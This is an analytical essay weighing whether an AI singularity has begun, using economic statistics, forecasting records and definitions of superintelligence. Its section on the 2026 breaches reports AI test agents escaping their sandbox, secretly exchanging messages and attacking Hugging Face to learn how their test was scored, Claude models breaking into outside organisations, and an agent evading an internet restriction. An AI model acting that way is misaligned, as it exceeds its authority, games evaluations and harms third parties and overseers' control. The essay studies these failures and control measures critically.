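Growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. Davidson attributes this to a loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and more output. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI could restart the loop, because a company can turn output directly into more AI workers by buying chips.

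*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) describes how a singularity would appear in economic statistics. It distinguishes technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them. An airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but going from one to none makes that figure infinite.

On the supply side, growth in output is a weighted average of growth in capital and growth in labour:

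$$g_Y=\alpha\,(g_K+g_A)+(1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K is growth in the amount of capital, g_A is growth in what each unit of capital can do, and g_L is the growth of labour. The weight α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus held labour constant and made capital 10% more productive every year. If α is 0.4, this innovation adds 4 points to growth, and if α is 0.8, it adds 8. Growth speeds up as α rises, although the rate of innovation stays the same. Once α reaches 1, no steady growth rate is possible. Output grows 10 points faster than the stock of capital, the extra output pays for more capital, and the larger stock raises the growth rate again.

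Whether α rises depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital as capital gets cheaper. Nordhaus used 1.25 in the simulation. If capital starts with 40% of income and effective capital per worker (its amount times its productivity) grows a thousandfold, capital's share rises to about 73% with an elasticity of 1.25, stays at 40% with an elasticity of exactly 1, and falls to about 11% with an elasticity of 0.8. It falls in the last case because machines have become so plentiful that most of the income goes to the remaining human work.

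Demand matters in a similar way, because a sector counts towards growth in proportion to what people spend on it. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it but may spend less on it in total. Growth then depends increasingly on slow sectors such as haircuts and live music. Growth accelerates only if buyers respond to lower prices so strongly that information takes up a larger share of their spending. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, but say this would increase the pressure to automate them.

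### Nordhaus's tests and the figures for 2026

Nordhaus tested the model on US data ending in the 2010s. On the demand side, he found no sign of the shift that a singularity requires. He also ran six tests on the supply side. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the article, summarises these six tests. The last column of the table adds recent figures.

| What he measured | Sign of a singularity | His result | Latest figures |
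|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Slowing | Up 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | Still rising |
| Price of capital | Falls very fast | Falling slowly, except for computers | Unclear |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Falling slightly | Unclear |
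| Information's share of capital | Comes to dominate | Rising, but more than a century from dominance | Probably rising faster |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Slowing | Real hourly pay up 1.0% over the year |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The two measures that were moving in the right direction would take about a century or more to reach the required level.

**Productivity.** Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The quarterly rate was 3.6%, but that rate varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Productivity is therefore growing faster than when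 Nordhaus wrote, but its growth rate has not been rising: the annual growth figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) fell from 2024 to 2025. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the gains so far predate AI.

The 2.1% will probably go up a little. The government has since revised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026). If hours worked stay as reported, this would add about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth over the year.

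Among the tests, **capital's share** provides the best evidence for a singularity. Labour's share of output in the same businesses fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, which the BLS called the lowest since its records began in 1947. The chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) peaks at 66.2% in 1960. On a wider measure, workers received 49.6% of all US income, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* (Hindustan Times), and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which they got less than half.

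Capital's share of income is still rising far too slowly to suggest a singularity. In Nordhaus's example, growth speeds up noticeably only once capital receives 80% of income. Labour's share was a little over 64% in 2001, so it has lost about 0.44 points a year, and at that pace capital would reach 80% in about 75 years. Even this calculation overstates capital's share, as the economist M. Ray Perryman explains in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), because nearly 17 cents of each dollar of income covers the wear of equipment and about 10 cents goes to taxes. The share left for profits, interest and rent rose from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. At that rate, it would take more than 250 years to reach 80%.

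Much of the fall also came before modern AI. Economists attribute it to cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions and the rise of a few very productive companies. AI may have contributed recently, partly through the large profits of technology companies, which employ few people. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of its staff.

**Wages.** In Nordhaus's model, a singularity makes wages soar even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, because people remain useful for some work and each of them has more and more capital to work with. In the actual data, labour's share has shrunk but wages have not soared. Real hourly compensation has risen 25% since the end of 2000, or about 0.9% a year, and the latest figure is similar, at 1.0%.

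Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), while housing investment shrank. Information's share of all capital is therefore probably rising faster than it was in Nordhaus's data. But a year's investment is small next to the existing buildings, roads and machines, and neither the investment figures nor the consumer price index can show whether capital as a whole is getting cheap.

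Nordhaus also considered whether the statistics might be missing the gains. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that the statistics measured digital products badly. The same concern applies to AI models, which can get much better at the same price. Nordhaus replied that if business inputs were far better than the statistics showed, the industries that bought them would appear to produce more from the same measured inputs. He found no broad rise of that kind. His reply applies to software that businesses use, but not to a free chatbot that helps someone with their homework.

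Some participants in the forum discussion doubted that a few decades of data could rule out a sudden change. Their doubt is fair, because a test that projects current trends forward will miss any singularity that begins with a break in the trend. The tests are better at showing whether an economic singularity is visible now, and none is visible in the figures for 2026.

### A fast sector in a slow economy

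Growth in AI companies' revenue and capital spending does look explosive. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from more than $40 billion in a report six weeks earlier. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres, up 77% from $410 billion.

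Together, the two revenue figures equal only about 0.4% of the roughly $33 trillion that the US economy produces in a year. This share overstates the companies' contribution, because some of their customers are abroad and much of their revenue pays for computing that other companies supply.

Suppose a sector makes up 1% of output and doubles in a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total output would rise from 100 to 102.98, so the economy would grow by about 3% instead of 2%.

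Growth then depends on prices. If the sector's output keeps doubling and its prices stay steady, its share of the economy rises each year. Economic growth is 3.9% in the second year and 14.7% in the fifth, and it passes Nordhaus's threshold in the sixth, at 24.2%. If the sector's prices halve whenever its output doubles, people keep spending 1% of their income on it, and growth stays at 3% or slightly less however long the doubling lasts. AI prices have been falling very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computing for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. But use has grown faster than prices have fallen, so the sector's revenue has grown and its share of the economy is rising for now. No sector can keep doubling for long without running short of customers, chips or electricity.

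Data-centre spending has the same problem of scale, and also an accounting problem. The planned increase of $315 billion is nearly 1% of US output. But part of the money goes to data centres abroad, and many of the computers in American data centres are imported, so statisticians subtract them from domestic output. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as computer and software investment added. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the US, so the net effect is probably positive.

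This spending is also weak evidence of what AI itself produces. Building a data centre adds to economic output, just as building a stadium would, whether or not the data centre is later put to good use.

### Firms, programmers and young workers

If AI were replacing labour across the economy, most firms would have to be using it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they do. Until late 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. When it began asking about AI in any business function, such as drafting marketing emails with a chatbot, the share answering yes jumped from about one firm in ten to more than one in six. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so combining the two series exaggerates the growth in AI use. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the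 Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half of firms. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt itself around it.

McKinsey (2026) surveyed managers for *The state of AI in 2026*. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported that AI had any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed flat at 37%. These are managers' own estimates and may overstate or understate AI's effect. Still, if agents were quickly replacing paid staff, the savings should have raised earnings at more companies.

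Software is the industry where AI helps most, so its results are more informative. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code programmers write with how much finished software comes out. MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A bottleneck could produce this gap. If writing code were 36% of the work of a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30% with no other changes. Downloads also depend on users' attention, which is scarce.

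The most worrying evidence about jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs.

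A competing explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped recruiting beginners. The original study addressed much of this by comparing workers within the same firm and checking that the pattern remained without technology firms. The within-firm comparison removes the effect of any shock that hits a whole firm equally, but not one that hits junior programmers in particular, such as a bank cancelling software projects because borrowing has become expensive. AI probably caused some of the gap. If the gap kept widening after the hiring slump ended, it would be much harder to explain without AI.

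### Rehiring and missing abundance

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus cites employers' hiring as evidence that the singularity has not arrived. He describes a "Klarna Effect", named after the Swedish payments company, in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly hire people again. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some executives now want to add people because of AI's costs and limitations. He reasons that these companies would not need to hire if machines could do everything an expert can do. He adds that the age of abundance promised by Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has not arrived.

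Rehiring is good evidence about those particular jobs, because the employers had a strong incentive to make the replacement work. It is weaker evidence about the economy, since many less publicized cuts may have lasted. The national figures support Marcus better than these anecdotes do. In September, employers laid off 1.6 million people, about as many as the month before, and had 7.5 million jobs open. If employers were replacing workers across the economy, output would rise quickly while total hours worked fell, but hours rose 0.2% over the year.

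His point about abundance needs some care, because inflation alone cannot refute abundance. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter and 5.0% in the second, but a central bank that aims for 2% inflation would try to keep prices rising at that rate even if machines made everything. How much people can buy is a better test. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in a year, so abundance has not reached people who live on their wages. Shareholders have done much better, although a rise in share prices reflects expected profits and does not necessarily mean that anyone has produced more goods.

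All this is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace people at most work, but not against the claim that a singularity has begun, if "singularity" means only that AI has started to speed up its own development.

### How long can the lag be?

The usual reply is that economic effects lag behind what a technology can do. Electric power reached American factories in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt their factories around small electric motors. Firms that adopt AI likewise have to reorganise work, connect the models to their records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

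The reply is reasonable but limited. If firms need three years to make full use of a model, the statistics for 2026 reflect the AI of 2023, which could do few jobs without help. They would then be almost useless for judging what Altman said in July 2026, and the fair test would be the statistics for 2029. However, a lag only delays an acceleration, so if AI's abilities are growing explosively, the economic figures should eventually grow the same way.

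The comparison with electricity is also weak because an electric motor could not redesign the factory, whereas a machine better than any manager or engineer could plan the reorganisation, write the connecting software and train the staff. It could also help people start new firms with no old habits to change. The more capable someone says AI is, the shorter the lag they should expect. Anyone who claims that superintelligence exists but that businesses will need forty years to use it has to explain why it would not do more to speed up the change.

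Some causes of delay last longer than others. Cost is a short-lived one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a task that needs a billion dollars of computing today would need about $250,000 worth in six years. Data centres take a few years to build. Drug trials, building permits and robot manufacturing could cause much longer delays, so slow progress in medicine or construction would be weak evidence against a singularity even in the 2030s.

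A lag is a weaker explanation for office work, because a company can get a new model over the internet on the day of its release. Even before the lag is over, firms that adopted AI early should pull ahead of their competitors, and more of them should report higher earnings each year. McKinsey's figure stayed flat at 37%, which counts against the lag explanation, though one year is a short time.

Five years seems a generous lag to allow for office work. Anyone who thinks the singularity had begun by July 2026 should therefore expect US productivity growth to have risen for several years in a row by about 2031, to well above the 3.2% of 2024. If growth is still near 2% then, a defender of the claim could extend the lag to ten years, and later to twenty. But if the lag can be extended every time growth falls short, the claim is compatible with any figures, including those of an ordinary economy.

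## Whether AI development has become unpredictable or uncontrollable

"Singularity" can also mean that AI development has become unpredictable or uncontrollable. Observers can test for both sooner than for a takeoff in economic growth, which may take years to appear in statistics.

### How to measure unpredictability

How hard a question feels to forecast may differ from how hard it turns out to be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interviewer asks a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, whether predicting when AI would help solve a Millennium problem was harder than usual. He replies that it did not feel harder, but that a question's real difficulty depends on how accurate people's answers prove to be.

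The error of a forecast is the difference between what happened at time t and what the forecaster had predicted h months earlier:

$$e_t(h)=y_t-f_{t-h}$$

Here y is the outcome and f is the forecast. Comparisons across years should use the same forecast horizon h, because people nearly always predict next month better than the next decade. The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. A forecaster who is 9, 10 and 11 points too low in three successive years can improve the next forecast by adding 10 points. One who is 20 points too low, then 25 too high, then 5 too low has an average error of zero, so no similar correction would help. If Vinge's "opaque wall" were approaching, these erratic errors would grow from year to year at the same h.

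### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Most errors in forecasting AI progress have been underestimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. The result on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell in "the far right tail" of what forecasters had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

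A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

The same people also made large errors about climate technology, but there they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount. Carbon capture has not entered a singularity, so a large forecasting error is not enough to show that AI has.

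In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts to predict the best AI score on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. But the benchmark had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

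*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that surprises like these make every other AI risk worse, because safety researchers and governments plan for slower progress than they get. This problem is serious, but because forecasts keep underestimating progress, planners could correct for the error by assuming that AI will improve faster than the typical expert predicts.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted at the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were unusually confident in AI.

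| What they predicted | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
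| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks and too optimistic on one. The largest benchmark error was 20 points, and the forecasts for revenue and public opinion were less accurate. Looking about one year ahead, the 2025 forecasts were generally closer than those Steinhardt's forecasters had made for MATH, although the comparison is imperfect because both the forecasters and the benchmarks had changed. The results still show that some people could foresee AI progress in 2025, whereas if it had been unpredictable, enthusiasts and sceptics would have done equally badly.

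Nobody has yet published a long series of forecasts on the same AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that collected near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon. Repeating that question every year would begin such a series, although METR would need longer tasks to score the answers.

### The Riemann proof as a forecasting failure

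The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like much stronger evidence of unpredictability. In November 2025, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, a page on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed December 2059 as the expected date of a proof. According to thezvi, by July 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it around 2035, still about nine years too late.

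If forecasters used everything they knew, their expected date would be as likely to move later as earlier. The date kept moving earlier, which suggests that they were reacting too slowly to the year's other results. The delay was partly due to many users leaving old predictions in place. The 2059 date also came from only 21 people.

Secrecy also explains some of the forecasting error. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, four days before he announced the proof, so some of the people who said 2035 were predicting a proof that already existed. Claude made the same mistake when a user asked it for the chance of a proof within about 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later concluded that it should have taken the question as a hint that someone might already have a proof.

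OpenAI had publicly announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the weaker proof was a "colossal shock" and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Leading experts had this large clue and still expected a long wait. Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" in a remark that thezvi dates to 35 days before the announcement.

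A few people predicted it correctly. Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt on an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that a proof would come by the end of 2026. In July, an X user called Myk wrote that the hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day the Lean community certified the proof. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem, proved in 1931, would collapse the following February. When thousands of people post guesses, someone will name the right day by luck.

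A panel of several hundred experts had been more cautious about a broader question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, at least one Millennium problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with Wladawsky-Berger (2025) giving 81% for the top quarter and 30% for the bottom quarter. The panel's figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir, in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. That forecast was too low in hindsight, but events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so it would be evidence of a broken method only if the panel's 20% forecasts came true much more often than that.

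Whether a forecast was wrong also depends on how the question was worded. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast went from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 by June 2026, a few months before the first AI solution. But the Riemann proof does not meet the question's conditions, because Alpöge guided Claude and no journal has published their work.

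### Did anyone overreact?

After the proof, attention moved to P versus NP, another Millennium problem. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check. A large sudoku, for instance, is easy to check but seems hard to solve. thezvi reports that the chance of an answer before 2028 on one prediction market rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19 and a 50% chance means even odds, so the rise from 5% to 50% was justified only if the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely in a world where someone soon settles P versus NP as in one where nobody does. Zvi Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he also thought the starting price had been too low. Traders may also have been responding to rumours. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026)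 mentions unsubstantiated talk of advances in factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty much encryption depends on. It confirms that P versus NP was still unsolved on 27 November.

At least one of the two market prices was probably a poor estimate, which shows that forecasters have very little idea when AI will solve a particular famous problem. Andrei Sobolevsky, a mathematician in Moscow, acknowledged this uncertainty in September when he guessed that most of the remaining Millennium problems would fall within five to ten years. In RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*, he adds that people can laugh at him in 2036 if he is wrong, or drink champagne with him if AI solves them all by New Year.

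### What people could still predict

AI forecasts can be fairly accurate about overall trends without predicting particular events, much as an actuary can closely predict how many people in a large city will die next year but not who they will be. Training compute grew at a fairly steady rate until 2024, and the best score on Epoch's index has done so since. Extending the index's trend from 2024 would have roughly predicted its level in September 2026, but would have given no information about the Riemann hypothesis. In the 2022 tournament, simply extending the current trend beat individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This was partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

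Ordinary events have not become unpredictable either. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup forecast questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won for the first time, and that AI systems also came second and fifth. Skill could not have affected the rankings if events a few months ahead were impossible to predict. AI may even make parts of the world more predictable while making its own progress harder to forecast.

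The evidence shows that AI has repeatedly surprised people, mostly by progressing faster than they expected, and that it is very uncertain which problem AI will solve next. It does not show that forecasting has stopped working, and Marcus also denies that people have lost the ability to see ahead. It is less clear whether forecasting works over ten or twenty years, because nobody can score those forecasts yet.

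### The breaches of 2026

The breach of Hugging Face that preceded Altman's claim took place between 11 and 13 July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their sealed environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

METR's independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. So they were still working on the test, but by means that nobody had authorised.

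Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had also broken into outside organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported three victims and said the incidents went back to April. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth victim, according to Reuters.

### From an escape to a loss of control

For AI to be beyond human control, agents must get past a barrier that was meant to hold, and do so against their developers' wishes. People must then fail to notice or respond in time, and be unable to stop the system even once they know about it.

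The July breach clearly meets the first two conditions. It partly meets the third, because OpenAI did not discover that its agents were involved until a week after the attack ended. It does not meet the last, because OpenAI shut the agents down. Brian Jackson, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, says a singularity would also require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all".

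The ability to sustain itself is a sensible requirement, because an agent that depends on one company's computers stops when the company turns them off, while one that could pay for computers elsewhere might not. It is less clear that an AI needs goals of its own, since a forest fire has none and can still be out of control. Riemer and Peter stress that an agent's goal is kept outside the model and that software has to feed it back in at every step. Engineers therefore know where to interrupt the loop, but they may not do so in time.

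### A badly locked door

Critics of the singularity claim blame the people who ran the tests. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face breach was "incompetence on both sides" and that OpenAI had not isolated its test properly. He helped design a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work on confidential data behind two firewalls, and he points out that the country's financial regulator has run trading algorithms in a safe environment for years. He describes the attack as tedious, amateurish automation that reached no confidential data.

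Marcus similarly argues that a person at OpenAI launched the test, that the company had not put its usual safeguards in place, and that a physical barrier would have prevented the breach. Riemer and Peter call the breach a "gross failure of security governance". They object to talk of a rogue agent because it shifts blame from the company to the technology it built.

They are right about responsibility, and right that better isolation would probably have stopped this attack. Crowcroft's description of the attack as amateurish automation is less convincing, because such automation does not usually involve hundreds of agents working together when their operator believes they are separate.

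The best reply is that a system is hard to control if it is safe only when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a company sets up each test correctly 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. Most mistakes would do no harm with a weak model, because it would never find the gaps they left. A stronger model finds more of these gaps, so the same rate of human error leads to more breaches as AI improves. This differs from the case of Crowcroft's health-service software, which was not searching for a way out.

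Isolation is also more practical for tests than for products. Customers pay for agents that can use the internet, and physically isolating such an agent would make it useless. Developers then have to rely on monitoring and on the model's tendency to stay within its instructions.

Some evidence suggests that this tendency is unreliable. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is a fault in the model's behaviour that a better firewall would not correct, so Riemer and Peter's diagnosis covers only part of the problem.

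Even so, the reply shows only that AI is dangerous to operate, not that people have lost control of it. Small mistakes with airliners and nuclear reactors can also have severe consequences, and engineers control these machines with backups and inspections. Marcus himself concedes that AI is "poorly controlled" and says this is nothing new.

### What the pauses show

Marcus writes that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to," and he attributes the companies' failure to do so mainly to greed. Later events support his claim that they can shut it off. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said late that month that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

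OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped a training run after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company also said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Both decisions meant delaying work during a close race, and they are direct evidence against the idea that no one can stop AI development.

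Correcting AI systems also appears to be harder than stopping them. OpenAI strengthened its controls in response to the July breach, but another incident followed in September. In the five months from July, attempts to stop AI systems worked, attempts to contain them sometimes failed, and attempts to correct them had mixed results.

The pauses do not show whether all the leading developers would stop together for a year instead of a few weeks, which depends on politics and competition. Each company chose when to stop and when to restart, and by December OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. A pause at one company does not slow the others, and according to Semafor, Anthropic's February safety policy no longer promises a pause for lack of safeguards when the company has no significant lead over its rivals. If the leading developers would not stop together, AI development might be beyond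 anyone's control in practice, even though every machine can be switched off.

A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. It also has to notice that something is wrong. In July, OpenAI did not realise that its agents had carried out the attack until four days after the victim announced it publicly. A company could test its ability to detect and stop a misbehaving agent with unannounced drills, in which staff have to identify the agent, find every copy and shut them all down within an hour. Repeated failures, especially if the agents obstructed the shutdown, would be much better evidence of lost control than another escape from a poorly isolated test.

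## How forecasters define and date superintelligence

Forecasters can score a prediction about a theorem or a benchmark because everyone can see what happened. To score one about superintelligence, they first need to replace the word with *resolution criteria*, conditions fixed in advance that decide whether the forecast event has happened. Groups have chosen such different criteria that their *timelines*, or forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, often concern different events. For example, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* lists Musk's date of the end of 2026 and a Metaculus median of 2033 in the same column of AGI dates. Musk meant AI smarter than any human, while the Metaculus date depends partly on when a robot can build a model Ferrari.

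### What Metaculus counts as general AI

Metaculus has two main questions on AGI. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To meet its criteria, a system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both, of the type that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize.
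2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be one unified system that can explain what it is doing, so nobody can qualify by bolting four specialised programs together.

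The question was still open in July 2026, although Blockchain News reported in February that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School considered several of the criteria met. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. But the Loebner contest last took place in 2019, in a very different format, and when Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025, administrators resolved it as "Ambiguous". An equivalent test would satisfy the main question, so the last obstacle may be getting someone to hold one. The SAT condition also has a practical flaw, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

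These problems may explain why the median date has moved later even though AI improved quickly. The median was 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025. Metaculus gave 23 June 2028 on 20 June 2026, and 23 August 2028 by 26 July, so the median moved ten months later in nine months. Forecasters would make predictions like these if they thought that AI could nearly pass the tests but that nobody would run them soon.

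Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy from February 2026, gives the criteria for the harder question, on the "first general AI system". At least some humans must be able to meet them. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to expose it. Given suitable robot arms and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must also average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

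This wording differs between two versions of the question, both of which can be called "the Metaculus definition". *When will the first general AI system be devised* also requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam, so an AI with one very weak subject could fail under that version and still pass under the other.

An AI could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers cognitive performance, and still not count as a general AI because it failed the robot condition. Readers also disagree about how demanding the criteria are. The software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought the harder Metaculus criteria described "a weak ASI". But traders in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a tiny play-money market on Manifold, gave a 76% chance that the system that meets the criteria will not deserve to be called AGI.

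Another question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), is about how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, the AI must match or beat the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including professional sport, though it may build separate robots to do so. The median gap was 42.2 months in November 2024 and about 33 months in October 2025. The October 2025 median for a superintelligent *oracle*, which only has to answer questions, was 22.4 months, so forecasters expected AI to need most of another year to master acting in the world.

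### From automated coder to ASI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones.

| Milestone | When an AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | It can do all AI research and development without people |
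| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The definition of ASI replaces Good's "far" and Bostrom's "greatly" with a number. If the best chess player has a rating of 2,840 and the median professional has 2,500, an ASI would need to beat the best player's rating by twice that 340-point gap. This would put it at 3,520, roughly the level of the best chess programs. But few activities have ratings, so anyone applying the definition to negotiation has to invent a scale first, and the result depends on that scale.

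The automated coder is easier to picture but no easier to observe, because no company will ever face the choice that defines it. Outsiders would have to infer what a company would choose from how much work its human engineers still do.

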